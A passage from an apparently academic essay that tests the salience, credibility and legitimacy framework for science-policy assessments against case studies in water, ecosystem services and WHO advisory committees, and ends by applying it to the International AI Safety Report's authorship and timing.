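The right balance of functions also depends on how the information will be used. Clark and Tomich's team distinguishes research that advances general understanding, advice to one decision maker, and support for negotiations among several. A Zimbabwean farmer choosing seed mainly needs a forecast that arrives on time and that they can understand. Groups bargaining over the same groundwater must also believe that no rival controlled the model, so accountability matters more to them.

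### Users first, experts next

Giving users and experts control at different stages can ease the conflict between salience and credibility, as in the US National Assessment. In Nebraska, the division was roughly as follows.

| Stage | Who leads | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and policy options | Farmers, district and state managers | Salience and legitimacy |
| Collecting local data | District technicians | Credibility with local users |
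| Building, running and reviewing the model | Scientists | Credibility |
| Presenting and discussing results | Scientists and users, through the mediators | Salience |

Cash and colleagues call this a selectively permeable boundary. Farmers can ask what a cap on pumping would do, but they cannot decide the answer. A mediator makes this easier because scientists can learn what users want without having every interested party present while they work.

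The stages are less separate in practice than in the table. Whoever chooses the questions can keep an awkward option, such as a ban on new wells, out of the model without changing any calculations. Results also raise new questions, so participants have to repeat the stages, as they did in Nebraska. Each round there gave farmers a chance to ask for something the previous one had left out.

The volcanologist Paolo Papale would separate the roles of scientists and officials more sharply. He argues that scientists should base their evaluations on science alone, give officials clear probabilities, and leave the decisions to them. This protects scientists from making decisions they weren't elected to make, a real danger where raising an alert level automatically triggers an evacuation. Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists can't restrict themselves to science when they explain a risk to people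 who must act on it. They found through interviews and observation at five observatories that meetings and telephone calls were crucial to helping users understand what an alert meant. The Zimbabwean evidence supports them, since farmers made more use of a forecast when they could discuss it. Even so, the people who ran the workshops explained the government's forecast and did not let farmers alter it.

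### Costs, time and trust

Boundary work takes a lot of time, and researchers may get little credit for it. Cook, Mascia and colleagues (2013), in *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary*, note that universities reward publications and grants more than work with practitioners. They suggest that a dedicated boundary organization is only one option, and that an agency can also employ its own researchers, set up joint projects with a university, or train its staff to use science. Employing researchers may be simpler than founding a new body, but it brings back the dangers of close embeddedness seen in Newfoundland.

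A mediator can also lose one side's support by appearing to belong to the other. A participant in a discussion at the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, said that when a research organisation hosts the talks, they tend to produce solutions that scientists like but nobody can use. When a political or operational body hosts them, scientists may disown the result. Mediators who answer to both sides reduce this risk, but either side can then withdraw its support, which is why the National Academies described them as "doubly vulnerable to dismantlement".

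The SERVIR programme shows how much a large boundary organization can require. The US space agency NASA and the foreign aid agency USAID ran it from 2005 to 2025 to help poorer countries use satellite data. It worked through regional hubs in Africa, Asia and Latin America, each based in an institution that governments in the region already trusted. Staff started with a decision an agency had to make, then looked for satellite data that could help. In Kenya, for instance, the drought authority added maps of seasonal water to its existing monthly bulletins.

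Deval, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations*, report that SERVIR produced more than 50 services, trained over 20,000 people and provided data used by more than 35 national or regional decision systems. Some of the authors work at NASA, so this is partly the programme's self-assessment.

US government support ended in 2025. Some partner agencies have kept their services running, which suggests that the hubs had passed on skills as well as data. Deval and colleagues caution that too little time has passed to know how many of these services will last.

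## Ecosystem service projects: testing the three conditions with data

Most of the evidence for the Harvard framework comes from case studies, and a researcher who knows that an assessment failed can usually find some quality it lacked. A stricter method is to score a set of projects on the same qualities and see which scores correlate with influence. Researchers tried this with projects on ecosystem services, the benefits people receive from nature, such as clean water from forests or coastal protection from mangroves.

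In *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge*, Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts (2016) presented what they believed was the first quantitative analysis of why some ecosystem services research affects policy. They found that legitimacy was associated with impact more often than salience or credibility was. To their surprise, credibility was not a significant predictor.

### Fifteen projects and one modelling tool

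All the cases came from the Natural Capital Project, a partnership between Stanford University, the conservation groups WWF and The Nature Conservancy, and others. Researchers in every case used the partnership's InVEST software, which estimates how changing the use of land or sea would affect the benefits people get from it. According to the University of Vermont, where two of the authors worked, the sample covered 15 policy decisions around the world. Outcomes ranged from new laws protecting coasts to better protection for species, and some projects had much more impact than others.

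The data came from expert reviews of the cases and surveys of decision-makers about how they perceived the science. Posner and his co-authors compared several measures of impact with the three qualities and with features of the process and the local context. The process measures included emails, telephone calls, and individual and group meetings. Contact with interested groups predicted impact better than credibility did. It was also associated with greater legitimacy, which the team defined as the perception that the research was unbiased and represented several perspectives.

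Studying projects that used the same tool makes it easier to separate the effect of the process from that of the science, which would be hard if one team had used a detailed model and another a rough estimate. But it also makes the result on credibility harder to interpret.

### What fifteen cases can show

Fifteen cases is a small sample. As a rough guide, a simple correlation across 15 cases has to be about 0.51 or more to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation between credibility and impact were 0.5, which most social scientists would call strong, a study of this size would fail to detect it about half the time. The result on credibility is therefore only weak evidence that credibility has no effect.

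The result is also weak evidence that legitimacy matters more than credibility. In an invented example with 15 cases, legitimacy has a correlation of 0.6 with impact and credibility has one of 0.4. Only the first is significant, but the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.13 to 0.85 for legitimacy and from −0.14 to 0.76 for credibility. They overlap so much that credibility could easily have the higher true correlation.

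Testing three qualities against several kinds of impact creates the opposite danger, that some results may look significant by chance. If a team ran twelve independent tests of qualities that had no effect, it would have a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result. The evidence for a quality is stronger if the quality predicts several measures of impact rather than one, though less so if the measures are closely related, as kinds of policy impact usually are.

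The decision-makers also gave their opinions after the events. An official whose government adopted a plan has reason to remember the process as fair, and one whose plan collapsed may blame the consultation. If so, impact would raise the legitimacy score, in addition to any effect of legitimacy on impact. Contact has the same problem, since a ministry that already intends to act will answer more emails and attend more meetings. Random invitations to the Zimbabwean workshops dealt with this problem, but nobody assigned the 15 governments to different amounts of consultation.

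The word "unbiased" also makes legitimacy hard to separate from credibility. An official who suspects that the modellers chose their data to suit a conservation group will doubt both the fairness of the process and the soundness of the results. If a survey records that suspicion under legitimacy, the legitimacy score includes part of what most people mean by credibility, which could make credibility look less important than it is.

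The study was partly a self-assessment, because its co-author Emily McKenzie worked for WWF and the Natural Capital Project. In *Why Social Science is the Key to Changing Everything* (Solie 2016), an interview for the partnership's website, McKenzie said that the team had been "warned off a quantitative approach" because so many things affect whether information has an impact. She wasn't sure that the result told them anything they hadn't already known "in our guts". It is somewhat reassuring that the finding matched their experience, but people who expected it also designed the study and interpreted the answers.

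### How a sample can hide a condition

Even with accurate scores, credibility could be essential to influence but fail to predict it when every project in the sample is credible enough. Statisticians call this problem restricted range. In the ten invented projects below, a government changes its policy only if it rates the research at least 5 out of 10 for both credibility and legitimacy.

| Project | Credibility | Legitimacy | Policy changed? |
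|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | No |
| B | 3 | 8 | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | No |
| D | 4 | 6 | No |
| E | 7 | 3 | No |
| F | 8 | 4 | No |
| G | 9 | 2 | No |
| H | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| I | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| J | 9 | 7 | Yes |

Credibility is a real condition here. Projects A, B and D were legitimate enough and failed only because the government doubted the science. But suppose a researcher samples only projects from a respected institute with a well-tested model, which leaves E to J. Among these six, credibility scores of 7, 8 and 9 each appear once with a policy change and once without. The correlations with policy change, counting a change as 1 and no change as 0, are as follows.

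| Sample | Credibility | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten projects | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Projects E to J only | 0.00 | 0.93 |

Credibility and legitimacy matter equally in this constructed example, but in the smaller sample legitimacy seems to explain nearly everything and credibility nothing. More projects like E to J would not help. The researcher needs projects like A and B, where officials thought the process was fair but the science was poor.

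The Natural Capital Project cases may well resemble E to J, because they shared a modelling tool and an expert network. The University of Vermont introduced the study by asking why some research changes policy while other studies "of equal quality" do not. If so, the result fits the Harvard framework well, since a project past the credibility threshold would gain little from more credibility, and the projects that failed would have done so for other reasons.

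This explanation may be wrong, because the scores recorded what officials thought, and officials can disagree about the same software. If their credibility scores varied widely, including some very low ones, restricted range would explain little, and the small sample or overlapping definitions would be better explanations.

In either case, the study is not a reason for scientists to neglect checking their work. The projects it compared already had a serious scientific method, so it can't show how officials would respond to a project without one. McKenzie said that the partnership would still need robust science, though she thought the harder problem was getting scientists, officials and local groups to work together.

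### What counts as an impact

A test also depends on what the researcher accepts as influence. McKenzie, Posner and Tillmann (2014), in *Understanding the use of ecosystem service knowledge in decision making*, had earlier examined three planning projects and distinguished conceptual, strategic and instrumental uses of research. Research is used conceptually when it changes how people think about a problem, strategically when they cite it to support a position or plan, and instrumentally when it directly shapes a decision. In Belize, where the government was drawing up a coastal plan, the team analysed what people said at meetings to see how their understanding and positions changed. In slides for a later talk, *The Impact of Ecosystem Services on Decisions*, Posner summarised the lesson as conceptual use coming first.

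*Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge* (2017) found the same pattern in a larger comparison of how people used ecosystem service research to manage land and water, covering 22 cases in Europe and Latin America. There were no reports of instrumental use, which the researchers defined strictly as knowledge serving as an impartial arbiter between policy options. Most cases showed some conceptual learning, which the researchers attributed to close interaction between scientists, practitioners and other interested groups. The comparison can reveal little about which qualities predict success, because instrumental use did not vary at all between cases and conceptual learning varied little.

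Some researchers avoid the problem by measuring opinions instead of decisions. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* compares how several policy experiments affected decision-makers' views, on the grounds that too many interacting variables determine a decision. Opinions are easier to measure, and measuring them catches the slow changes in thinking that the Harvard researchers considered important. However, an official can view the evidence favourably after an experiment and still vote against the policy.

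### Water managers in Arizona

Other studies examine how people judge salience, credibility and legitimacy, but not whether those judgments lead to influence. In 2010 Dave White and colleagues published a study of WaterSim, a computer model of water supply and demand in the Phoenix area. Arizona State University showed the model to water managers in a "decision theater", a room with large surrounding screens where they could watch the effects of different assumptions. The researchers then analysed the managers' individual responses for comments on the three qualities.

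The managers were fairly critical of the model's validity, its relevance to their work and its possible bias. They also differed from one another, and White's team concluded that improving the model on one quality could make it worse on another. WaterSim was meant to be a boundary object that scientists and managers could both use, but its impressive presentation wasn't enough to make it one. The Nebraska groundwater model was better received, probably in part because farmers and managers had helped to choose its questions over many years. White's team likewise recommended repeated rounds of work with users. Their study is good evidence that one audience can judge the same model in several ways, but it didn't follow the managers to see whether those judgments affected any decision about water.

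### Advisory committees at the World Health Organization

Evidence from outside environmental policy is especially useful because the framework was developed without it. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) reports interviews with staff who set up expert committees on subjects such as vaccines, essential medicines and tuberculosis. Of the 68 people identified at the Geneva headquarters, 41 agreed to take part. Six interviews were a pilot, and the researchers analysed the other 35, which took place between March and June 2016 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Among other things, they asked each person to name the single most important feature of a committee for making its advice high in quality, relevant and legitimate.

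The researchers wrote "quality" instead of "credibility" because they hoped to find standards, such as a proper review of the evidence, that didn't depend on what an outside audience thought. This departs from the Harvard view that each audience judges salience, credibility and legitimacy for itself.

Staff described trade-offs much like those in the environmental cases. They wanted to involve people with the power to act on the advice, but also to protect the scientists from them. They tried to shield committees from political pressure while staying aware of the politics around an issue. They thought committee members should be independent of the WHO, their own employers and the governments that would receive the advice. Several had to remind members that they were not there to represent their country. Some thought the rules on conflicts of interest focused on money and paid too little attention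 to other ties, such as a member's job with a charity that runs projects in the field under review.

The 2009 influenza pandemic shows how protecting experts' independence can damage trust. The WHO kept secret the names of the experts who advised it on declaring the pandemic, to shield them from commercial and other pressure. This may have protected the quality of the advice, but outsiders could not check who had given it. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* criticised the secrecy and the failure to disclose the experts' interests. A review committee later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the advice or the decisions, but it still recommended publishing such advisers' names and relevant relationships when they are appointed.

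One interviewee said that the WHO sometimes convened a committee for "political cover" rather than because it needed technical advice. Another said that reports could carry a notice attributing controversial opinions to the experts alone, so that member states would not attack the organisation. Using committees this way makes influence harder to measure. If officials want experts to endorse a policy they have already chosen, the report will come before the formal decision without having caused it.

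The interviews support the claim that trade-offs are common, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears because the researchers wrote their questions partly to draw out choices that might force trade-offs. They also interviewed the people who organise committees rather than the health ministries that use the advice. These staff can describe the compromises they made but are less well placed to say whether a ministry trusted the result.

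*When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* comes closer to a controlled comparison. It examines how the WHO developed policies on two preventive malaria treatments for children, one given in infancy and the other during the malaria season. The researchers interviewed 29 people between October 2014 and October 2015, including members of two WHO advisory committees and staff of the Gates Foundation, which had funded the trials of both treatments. Interviewees judged one policy process negatively and the other positively. Both involved the same organisation, disease and funder, which rules out several other explanations for the difference. But the treatments and their trials differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a fair process.

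### Testing for a minimum

None of these studies tests the claim that an assessment needs a minimum level of each quality to have influence. A correlation shows whether higher scores tend to go with more influence, but not whether there is a minimum. The natural test is to look for assessments that changed policy even though their users found them irrelevant, unsound or unfair.

Such a test would need failures of every kind, including the valuation studies that McKenzie said "sit on a shelf and gather dust". Researchers would have to set the minimum rating in advance, collect users' ratings before the decision, and include enough low-scoring cases. In the invented data, all four projects with low credibility failed. If credibility made no difference and half of all projects succeeded, all four would still fail by chance one time in sixteen, while ten out of ten would fail about once in a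 thousand.

More recent work has tended to assume that the threshold exists. *From regional climate models to usable information* (2024), a discussion of local climate projections, uses a working definition in which information is usable if it is salient enough, credible enough and legitimate enough. Because this is a definition, it cannot be proved wrong as a prediction could be.

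## Objections to the framework and the replies

If "usable information" means information that is salient, credible and legitimate enough, then information that lacks one of the three cannot be usable. Some critics suspect that the Harvard claim about influence is also true by definition, so that no evidence could count against it.

### Whether the threshold claim can fail

Cash and colleagues hold that an assessment needs a minimum level of salience, credibility and legitimacy to have influence, but that reaching all three minimums does not guarantee influence.

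| The audience's ratings | The assessment has influence | It has none |
|---|---|---|
| All three above the minimum | Fits the claim | Fits, because the three are not sufficient |
| At least one below the minimum | Contradicts the claim | Fits the claim |

Only an influential assessment that fell below the minimum for salience, credibility or legitimacy would contradict the claim. An analyst can find such a case only by measuring those ratings separately from influence. An analyst who infers the ratings from what happened will conclude that every influential assessment passed all three minimums, whatever the facts are. Analysts also have a lot of freedom in explaining a failure, because they can pick any of the three qualities and any of several audiences. The two Harvard papers on the Global Biodiversity Assessment emphasised different qualities for the same failure, and nobody recorded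 the delegates' opinions in 1995 in a form that could settle the matter.

Later research has often worked backwards from outcomes too. In *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013) drew on two workshops of eleven people each and eight interviews, all with scientists and policymakers experienced in biodiversity policy. They asked workshop participants to describe why a project had succeeded or failed in influencing its audience, then to link their explanations to the three qualities. This is a good way to collect ideas but a poor way to test the framework, because people who know that a project failed and are given three qualities to explain it will probably pick one, whether or not it caused the failure.

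The same research offers a partial remedy. The team reduced 44 explanations to 14 features of a project, such as its independence, continuity and procedures for checking quality. An outsider can record many of these before anyone knows the result, for example by noting who sat on the panel and whether the report came out before the decision.

Such records can't replace the audience's own ratings. An independent test would have to measure the features of the process, each audience's opinion of it, and what that audience later did. It would also have to name the audiences in advance, because almost any report displeases somebody. The framework could then fail if audiences distrusted a process that had every recommended feature, or if they acted on an assessment they had rated as unfair.

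Defenders can reply that "Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy" offers propositions to explore, and that a checklist can remind an organiser to consult the people affected even if it isn't falsifiable. This is a fair defence of the checklist, but not of the stronger claim that an assessment needs a minimum level of each attribute, which remains a plausible conjecture until somebody measures that minimum independently.

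### Blurred definitions

In 2015 Ulrich Heink and colleagues questioned how researchers could define and measure salience, credibility and legitimacy, and whether these qualities make an assessment effective or just tend to be present in effective ones.

Definitions shift from one author to the next. In the Harvard papers, legitimacy concerns the fairness of the process. Cook and colleagues begin with much the same definition, but later write that conservation measures lack legitimacy for managers if they cost too much to carry out. A manager can consider a study fair and still be unable to afford the measures it recommends, so on the Harvard definitions the problem is closer to a lack of salience. Cook and colleagues also suggest that findings from qualitative research can have low credibility among quantitative researchers but high legitimacy for decision makers. Those decision makers may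 just believe the findings, which is credibility on the Harvard definitions.

Transparency raises a similar problem because Sarkki and colleagues count it towards both credibility and legitimacy. If a survey showed that officials used assessments more when the data were published, one researcher could attribute this to credibility and another to legitimacy.

The definition of success overlaps with the qualities too. Sarkki and colleagues call a body that links science and policy effective if, among other things, it meets the needs and expectations of its participants. But meeting users' needs is most of what relevance means. A researcher who scored relevance and effectiveness by these definitions would find them correlated even if relevance had no effect on policy.

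A shared cause could produce the same pattern. A government that has invested in science for decades may both trust expert panels and have the staff to act on their advice. A researcher could test this by giving similar groups of officials the same report, inviting only some of them to comment on the draft, and checking whether those officials rated it as fairer and used it more. The Zimbabwean workshops came close to this design, but they changed farmers' understanding of the forecast as well as their role in the discussion.

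These problems are serious for anyone comparing scores across studies. They matter less to an organiser, who can replace "legitimacy" with a plain question, such as whether the people who would pay for a policy had a say in the study. The answer is useful whether it counts as salience, credibility or legitimacy.

### Missing factors

Some critics accept the three qualities but think the list is too short. Sarkki and colleagues would first add the time that participants have. One interviewee recalled that volunteers on Britain's two-year National Ecosystem Assessment were exhausted after thirteen months. Officials are also short of time, though researchers have studied this much less. Their employers may regard a long scientific discussion as time away from proper work, and may not authorise the travel. Officials also change posts often to advance their careers, taking with them what they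 learned about the science and the scientists.

Another constraint is the conflict between speed and careful checking. One policymaker told Sarkki and colleagues, "we cannot wait for three years" for a study and its peer-reviewed papers. They suggest that organisers can ease this conflict by learning the dates of decisions early and sharing interim results, though officials may then commit to a position based on weak early evidence.

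Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues, including Heink, proposed a fourth attribute, "iterativity", in a second paper, *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy* (2015). By this they mean continuous exchange in several directions between science, policy and society, instead of a single delivery of results. They introduced it because a project team can work hard on the other three attributes and still have no impact.

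Repeated contact probably does matter, as it did in Nebraska and in the biodiversity assessments. But it is part of how people work together, whereas salience, credibility and legitimacy are opinions that users hold. It fits better as a way of earning favorable opinions than as a fourth item on the list. The original researchers also treated assessment as a long social process, so the proposal mainly restores what people lose when they shorten the framework to three words.

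Australian research on urban water challenged the framework more directly. Dunn and Laing (2017) carried out more than seventy interviews with policymakers for *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*. They concluded that these three qualities, commonly abbreviated as CRELE, reflect how scientists see the problem and poorly predict what policymakers care about. They proposed applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility (ACTA) instead. The policymakers they interviewed gave much lower priority to credibility and legitimacy.

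In a short response, *What use is CRELE?*, Tangney (2017) argued that interviews of this kind should not be the only basis for judging a framework's worth. He found ambiguities in CRELE that Dunn and Laing had left unresolved, and warned of dangers in replacing it with ACTA. He considered CRELE flawed but thought it pointed to the right priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

Dunn and Laing's interviews are good evidence of what water officials notice when they look for research, but weaker evidence of what those officials could do without. Someone choosing a dentist may talk about opening hours and never mention qualifications, because they assume every dentist has them. Officials who mostly receive work from universities and government laboratories may likewise take credibility for granted. Legitimacy may also matter less to the officials interviewed than to the households who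 will pay higher water bills.

The Harvard researchers' definition of salience already includes timing and applicability, and Dunn and Laing acknowledge that their list in effect counts relevance twice. Their criteria are therefore most useful as a fuller account of salience. Replacing the framework with them entirely would be risky, because a lobbyist's briefing can be applicable, comprehensive, timely and easy to read but still wrong.

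The two sides also disagree about what the framework is for. Dunn and Laing treat it as a description of policymakers' concerns, while Tangney defends it partly as a guide to what those concerns ought to be. Evidence about what officials want can show that the description is wrong, but it cannot refute a claim about what they ought to want.

According to Cook and colleagues, conservation managers also cite obstacles unrelated to anyone's opinion of the science: a lack of money and staff, bureaucratic restrictions, and organisations that do not encourage the use of research. The Harvard researchers allowed for this by calling the three qualities insufficient and by discussing users' capacity. That protects their claim from refutation, but an assessor who concentrates on the three qualities could still spend years improving a report for an agency that lacks the means to act on it.

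### Who decides what is credible or fair

The framework treats credibility and legitimacy as judgments made by an audience, but it leaves open where those judgments come from. Powerful groups can shape them. An industry can pay for attacks on a study and then cite the resulting doubt as proof that the study lacks credibility. A government can call a process unfair because it dislikes the findings. The framework records low ratings in both cases, just as it does when inshore fishermen have good reason to distrust a stock estimate.

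Experts also shape these judgments. *Credibility in Policy Expertise* (Williams, 2019) draws on 75 people's descriptions of their work at twelve universities, think tanks and government agencies that study international development in Britain, Australia and the United States. Williams found that researchers sought credibility by presenting themselves as nearer to or further from policymaking. They might stress slow, rigorous research on one occasion and quick, responsive analysis on another. Both descriptions can be accurate, but if credibility depends partly on how researchers present themselves, an organisation can become more credible without improving its research.

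Politicians may also turn to an assessment after making up their minds. One participant in the biodiversity workshops said that politicians want "facts that support their views". Sarkki and colleagues report that when fisheries scientists offered a range of options, policymakers often chose the most optimistic one or went beyond it. The overfishing that followed damaged the reputation of the science. Another interviewee said that officials were comfortable with uncertainty as long as it did not embarrass them over their earlier statements.

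In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, written for the British Academy, Oliver and Pearce (2023) reviewed research and conducted case studies of clean air zones, genetically modified crops and monkeypox. They accept that perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy determine whether policymakers use evidence, but they list very different kinds of use, including answering a question, strengthening an argument and undermining an opponent. They also find that policymakers can enlarge or reduce the role of science by how they present a problem.

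A report can be salient, credible and legitimate and still change nothing, for example when an official uses it as the "political cover" that a WHO interviewee described. To detect this, a researcher needs a record of what the official intended before the report appeared, because counting citations alone would make the report look influential.

The framework has one strength here: it treats each audience's judgment separately, so a rich country's ministry cannot decide for everyone that an assessment was fair. But somebody still has to choose which audiences to satisfy, and an organiser who wants influence will naturally choose those with the power to act or to block. Sarkki and colleagues note that a right of veto can increase legitimacy but also let vested interests hold up the work, a familiar risk when governments approve climate summaries. People with neither a veto nor a vote can distrust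 a report without reducing its influence. The objection about power therefore largely succeeds. The three conditions can show that a group distrusts an assessment, but explaining the distrust and deciding how much it should count require a separate study of interests and institutions.

### A revision for an age of distrust

Almost two decades after the first papers, David Cash returned to the framework with Patricio Belloy in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (2020). They asked whether it remained useful given the need to connect local and global knowledge, demands for equity, rapid change in digital technology, and a "post-truth" politics in which large groups reject expert findings. They tentatively concluded that it did.

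They offer their revision as hypotheses. They expect explicit efforts to link local and global levels to increase salience, credibility and legitimacy, and therefore to connect knowledge with action. They also expect fairer outcomes when organisers give special attention to salience and legitimacy, and suggest that more formal norms for establishing credibility could help counter distrust.

In the referees' reports, which the journal published, one referee wrote that the paper could read as "an uncritical reconfirmation of an existing framework". Another doubted that formal norms would help when communities can disregard data that others consider critical. A referee also objected that the discussion of post-truth politics dealt only with credibility and left out people's values and the undisclosed money behind many attacks on science. Cash and Belloy agreed, and added material on how legitimacy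 and credibility affect each other.

Digital technology can make an assessment easier or harder to challenge. Open data lets outsiders check a result, which can raise both credibility and legitimacy. But a complex analysis that produces "the answer" from hidden assumptions can shut out the people it affects, a point that one referee raised and the revised paper acknowledges. A fast analysis might therefore meet an official's deadline but leave everyone else unable to challenge it.

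The revision applies the framework to new circumstances but does not test it. The comparative case studies proposed for the hypothesis about local and global links would have the same weakness as the original studies unless researchers recorded the ratings before they knew the outcomes. The hypothesis also assumes that higher ratings will lead to action, which is the claim that most needs testing.

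Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, reject the idea of a post-truth age as ahistorical, because it implies a past in which politics rested on agreed facts. In their view, societies work out what they know and how they should be governed through a single process, which they call co-production. The dispute over Indian methane, which measurement alone could not settle, illustrates this. If Jasanoff and Simmet are right, an assessor cannot secure credibility with technical rules first and deal with legitimacy afterwards. That counts against relying on formal norms of credibility, though it fits the Harvard researchers' view that salience, credibility and legitimacy affect one another.

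More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Oliver and Pearce found that using science does not in itself increase public trust in a policy. People trust institutions, leaders and processes that they see as competent, honest and fair. In workshops on how to present evidence, participants preferred to keep it in a separate section from the argument for the policy. Policy professionals also wanted documents to discuss uncertainty. These stated preferences suggest that an assessor need not hide doubt to keep an official's attention, but they don't show that a hostile reader would change their mind.

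### Influence and merit

An assessment can have influence without deserving it. The northern cod estimates were salient, credible and legitimate inside the Canadian fisheries department, and the department's confidence in them made their errors more damaging.

Trying to influence decisions can also weaken a sound report. Scientists working on the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook* considered the uncertainties in their extinction scenarios among their key findings, but according to one of them, the summary left these out. Policymakers wanted strong messages about tipping points, the levels of damage beyond which an ecosystem changes abruptly, and such messages made the problem more concrete for the delegates. Policymakers also wanted The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity, an international project that puts monetary values on nature, to produce figures in euros before the 2009 climate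 conference in Copenhagen. A participant admitted that it was "sometimes hard to really get science behind" what they expected.

This does not always happen. One policymaker told Sarkki and colleagues that officials can deal with ambiguity, and that they often ignore advice presented as absolute truth because it leaves them no choice. The monetary valuation project's messages also became more cautious once the early ones had won an audience. But readers of the first figures could not know that qualifications would follow.

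A persuasive error can do a lot of harm. In a hypothetical case, a park manager can spend $4 million to keep an invasive plant out of a wetland. Without treatment, there is a 50 percent chance that the plant will spread and cause $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $5 million, so treatment is the better choice. A perfectly accurate survey would let the manager treat the wetland only when necessary. That would reduce the expected cost to $2 million, which makes the survey worth up to $2 million. But if the survey wrongly finds that the plant won't spread and the manager trusts it, the manager will do nothing and lose $10 million, instead of the $4 million the manager would have spent on treatment after ignoring the survey.

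Accurate information can also be worth very little. If the chance of spread is 90 percent, the manager will almost certainly need to treat the wetland anyway, so even a perfect survey saves only $400,000 on average. The manager might find the survey relevant, sound and fair, yet do better to spend the money on treatment. Cook and colleagues observe that conservationists rarely make this calculation and that more research does not always lead to better decisions.

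The three conditions therefore leave several questions to other standards.

| Question | What users' ratings can show | What else an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the findings true? | Whether users believe them | Independent checks, and a comparison of past forecasts with events |
| Was the process fair? | Whether users felt fairly treated | A record of who could take part and how the authors dealt with objections |
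| Was the work worth its cost? | Whether users wanted it | An estimate of how much it could improve the decision |
| Did its influence do good? | Little, since users may welcome a harmful policy | Evidence of the results, and a judgment about whose interests count |

Defenders of the framework can accept all this, because its purpose is to explain influence. The difficulty arises when assessors use it as a guide to good practice. It then has to require that an assessment deserve belief and treat people fairly, and an assessor who aims only at high ratings may produce one that does neither. Oliver and Pearce make the related argument that scientific and political institutions should become more trustworthy instead of expecting the public to trust them more.

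Salience needs the same care because, as Sarkki and colleagues point out, knowledge can be relevant to policy without policymakers demanding it. An early warning may matter enormously to a ministry that has not asked for it and sees no use for it yet, but its salience is low on the Harvard definition because the ministry doesn't find it relevant. An assessor who studied only what ministries already wanted would never issue the warning. Participants in the biodiversity workshops therefore wanted some research to remain independent of immediate policy needs, so that scientists could identify problems before officials knew to ask about them.

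## The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. With the support of 28 countries and the European Union, Britain commissioned a "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software.

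The Harvard researchers did not study AI, so applying salience, credibility and legitimacy to the report extends their framework beyond the evidence behind it. Nobody appears to have published a survey or interview study of how users judge the report, so a particular audience's view of it can only be inferred from who took part, what they wrote and what officials have said.

### Who writes it

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, has chaired every edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers, most of them at universities and research institutes. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to 24 senior advisers, a panel of government nominees, and reviewers from 18 industry and 30 civil society organisations. The writers take up comments where they think it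 appropriate. Bengio makes the final decision under procedures the UK government set for the first report.

Governments have much less control over the International AI Safety Report than over the climate panel's summaries. Members of the report's own panel give technical feedback but do not approve the text, and according to a disclaimer, the findings do not necessarily represent the views of any government.

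Britain commissioned the report and owns the copyright. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff work at its AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio advises. After the 2025 edition, the UK government agreed to keep the secretariat until countries chose a long-term international home for it.

Both full editions came out just before an international AI summit. The dates of the shorter updates come from PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

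| Date | Publication | Summit or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| January 2025 | First full edition | Paris summit, February 2025 |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | Capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition | Delhi summit, February 2026 |

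Several people who wrote the interim report, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Stephen Casper of MIT, also wrote for the 2026 edition. The Harvard researchers would expect this continuity to help.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report aims to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

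In an example with invented figures, an unnecessary rule would cause a country a loss of 10, and waiting a year for better evidence would cause a loss of 50 if the danger proved real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) from acting now and 50 × p from waiting. The two are equal when p is one in six. A minister who puts p at 20 percent should act, and one who puts it at 10 percent should wait. An assessment that moved the minister from one figure to the other would change the best decision without settling whether the danger is real. The example assumes that the rule would work, which is often harder to judge than the probability of the danger.

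The 2026 edition adds scenarios and forecasts that draw on research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. These should make the report more useful to a minister in this position, if they are still current when the minister reads them.

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. At that rate the figure doubles in less than eight months, so a number in an annual report may be badly out of date before the next edition. The team introduced the Key Updates for this reason. It had argued that the field was moving far too fast for one report a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview with him at the launch. The climate panel can work on a much longer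 cycle because its subject changes more slowly.

The scope also makes the report more relevant to some governments than to others. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) pointed out that the interim report left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already have large effects. The interim report also covered only risks, though many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's co-authors, had also helped write the interim report.

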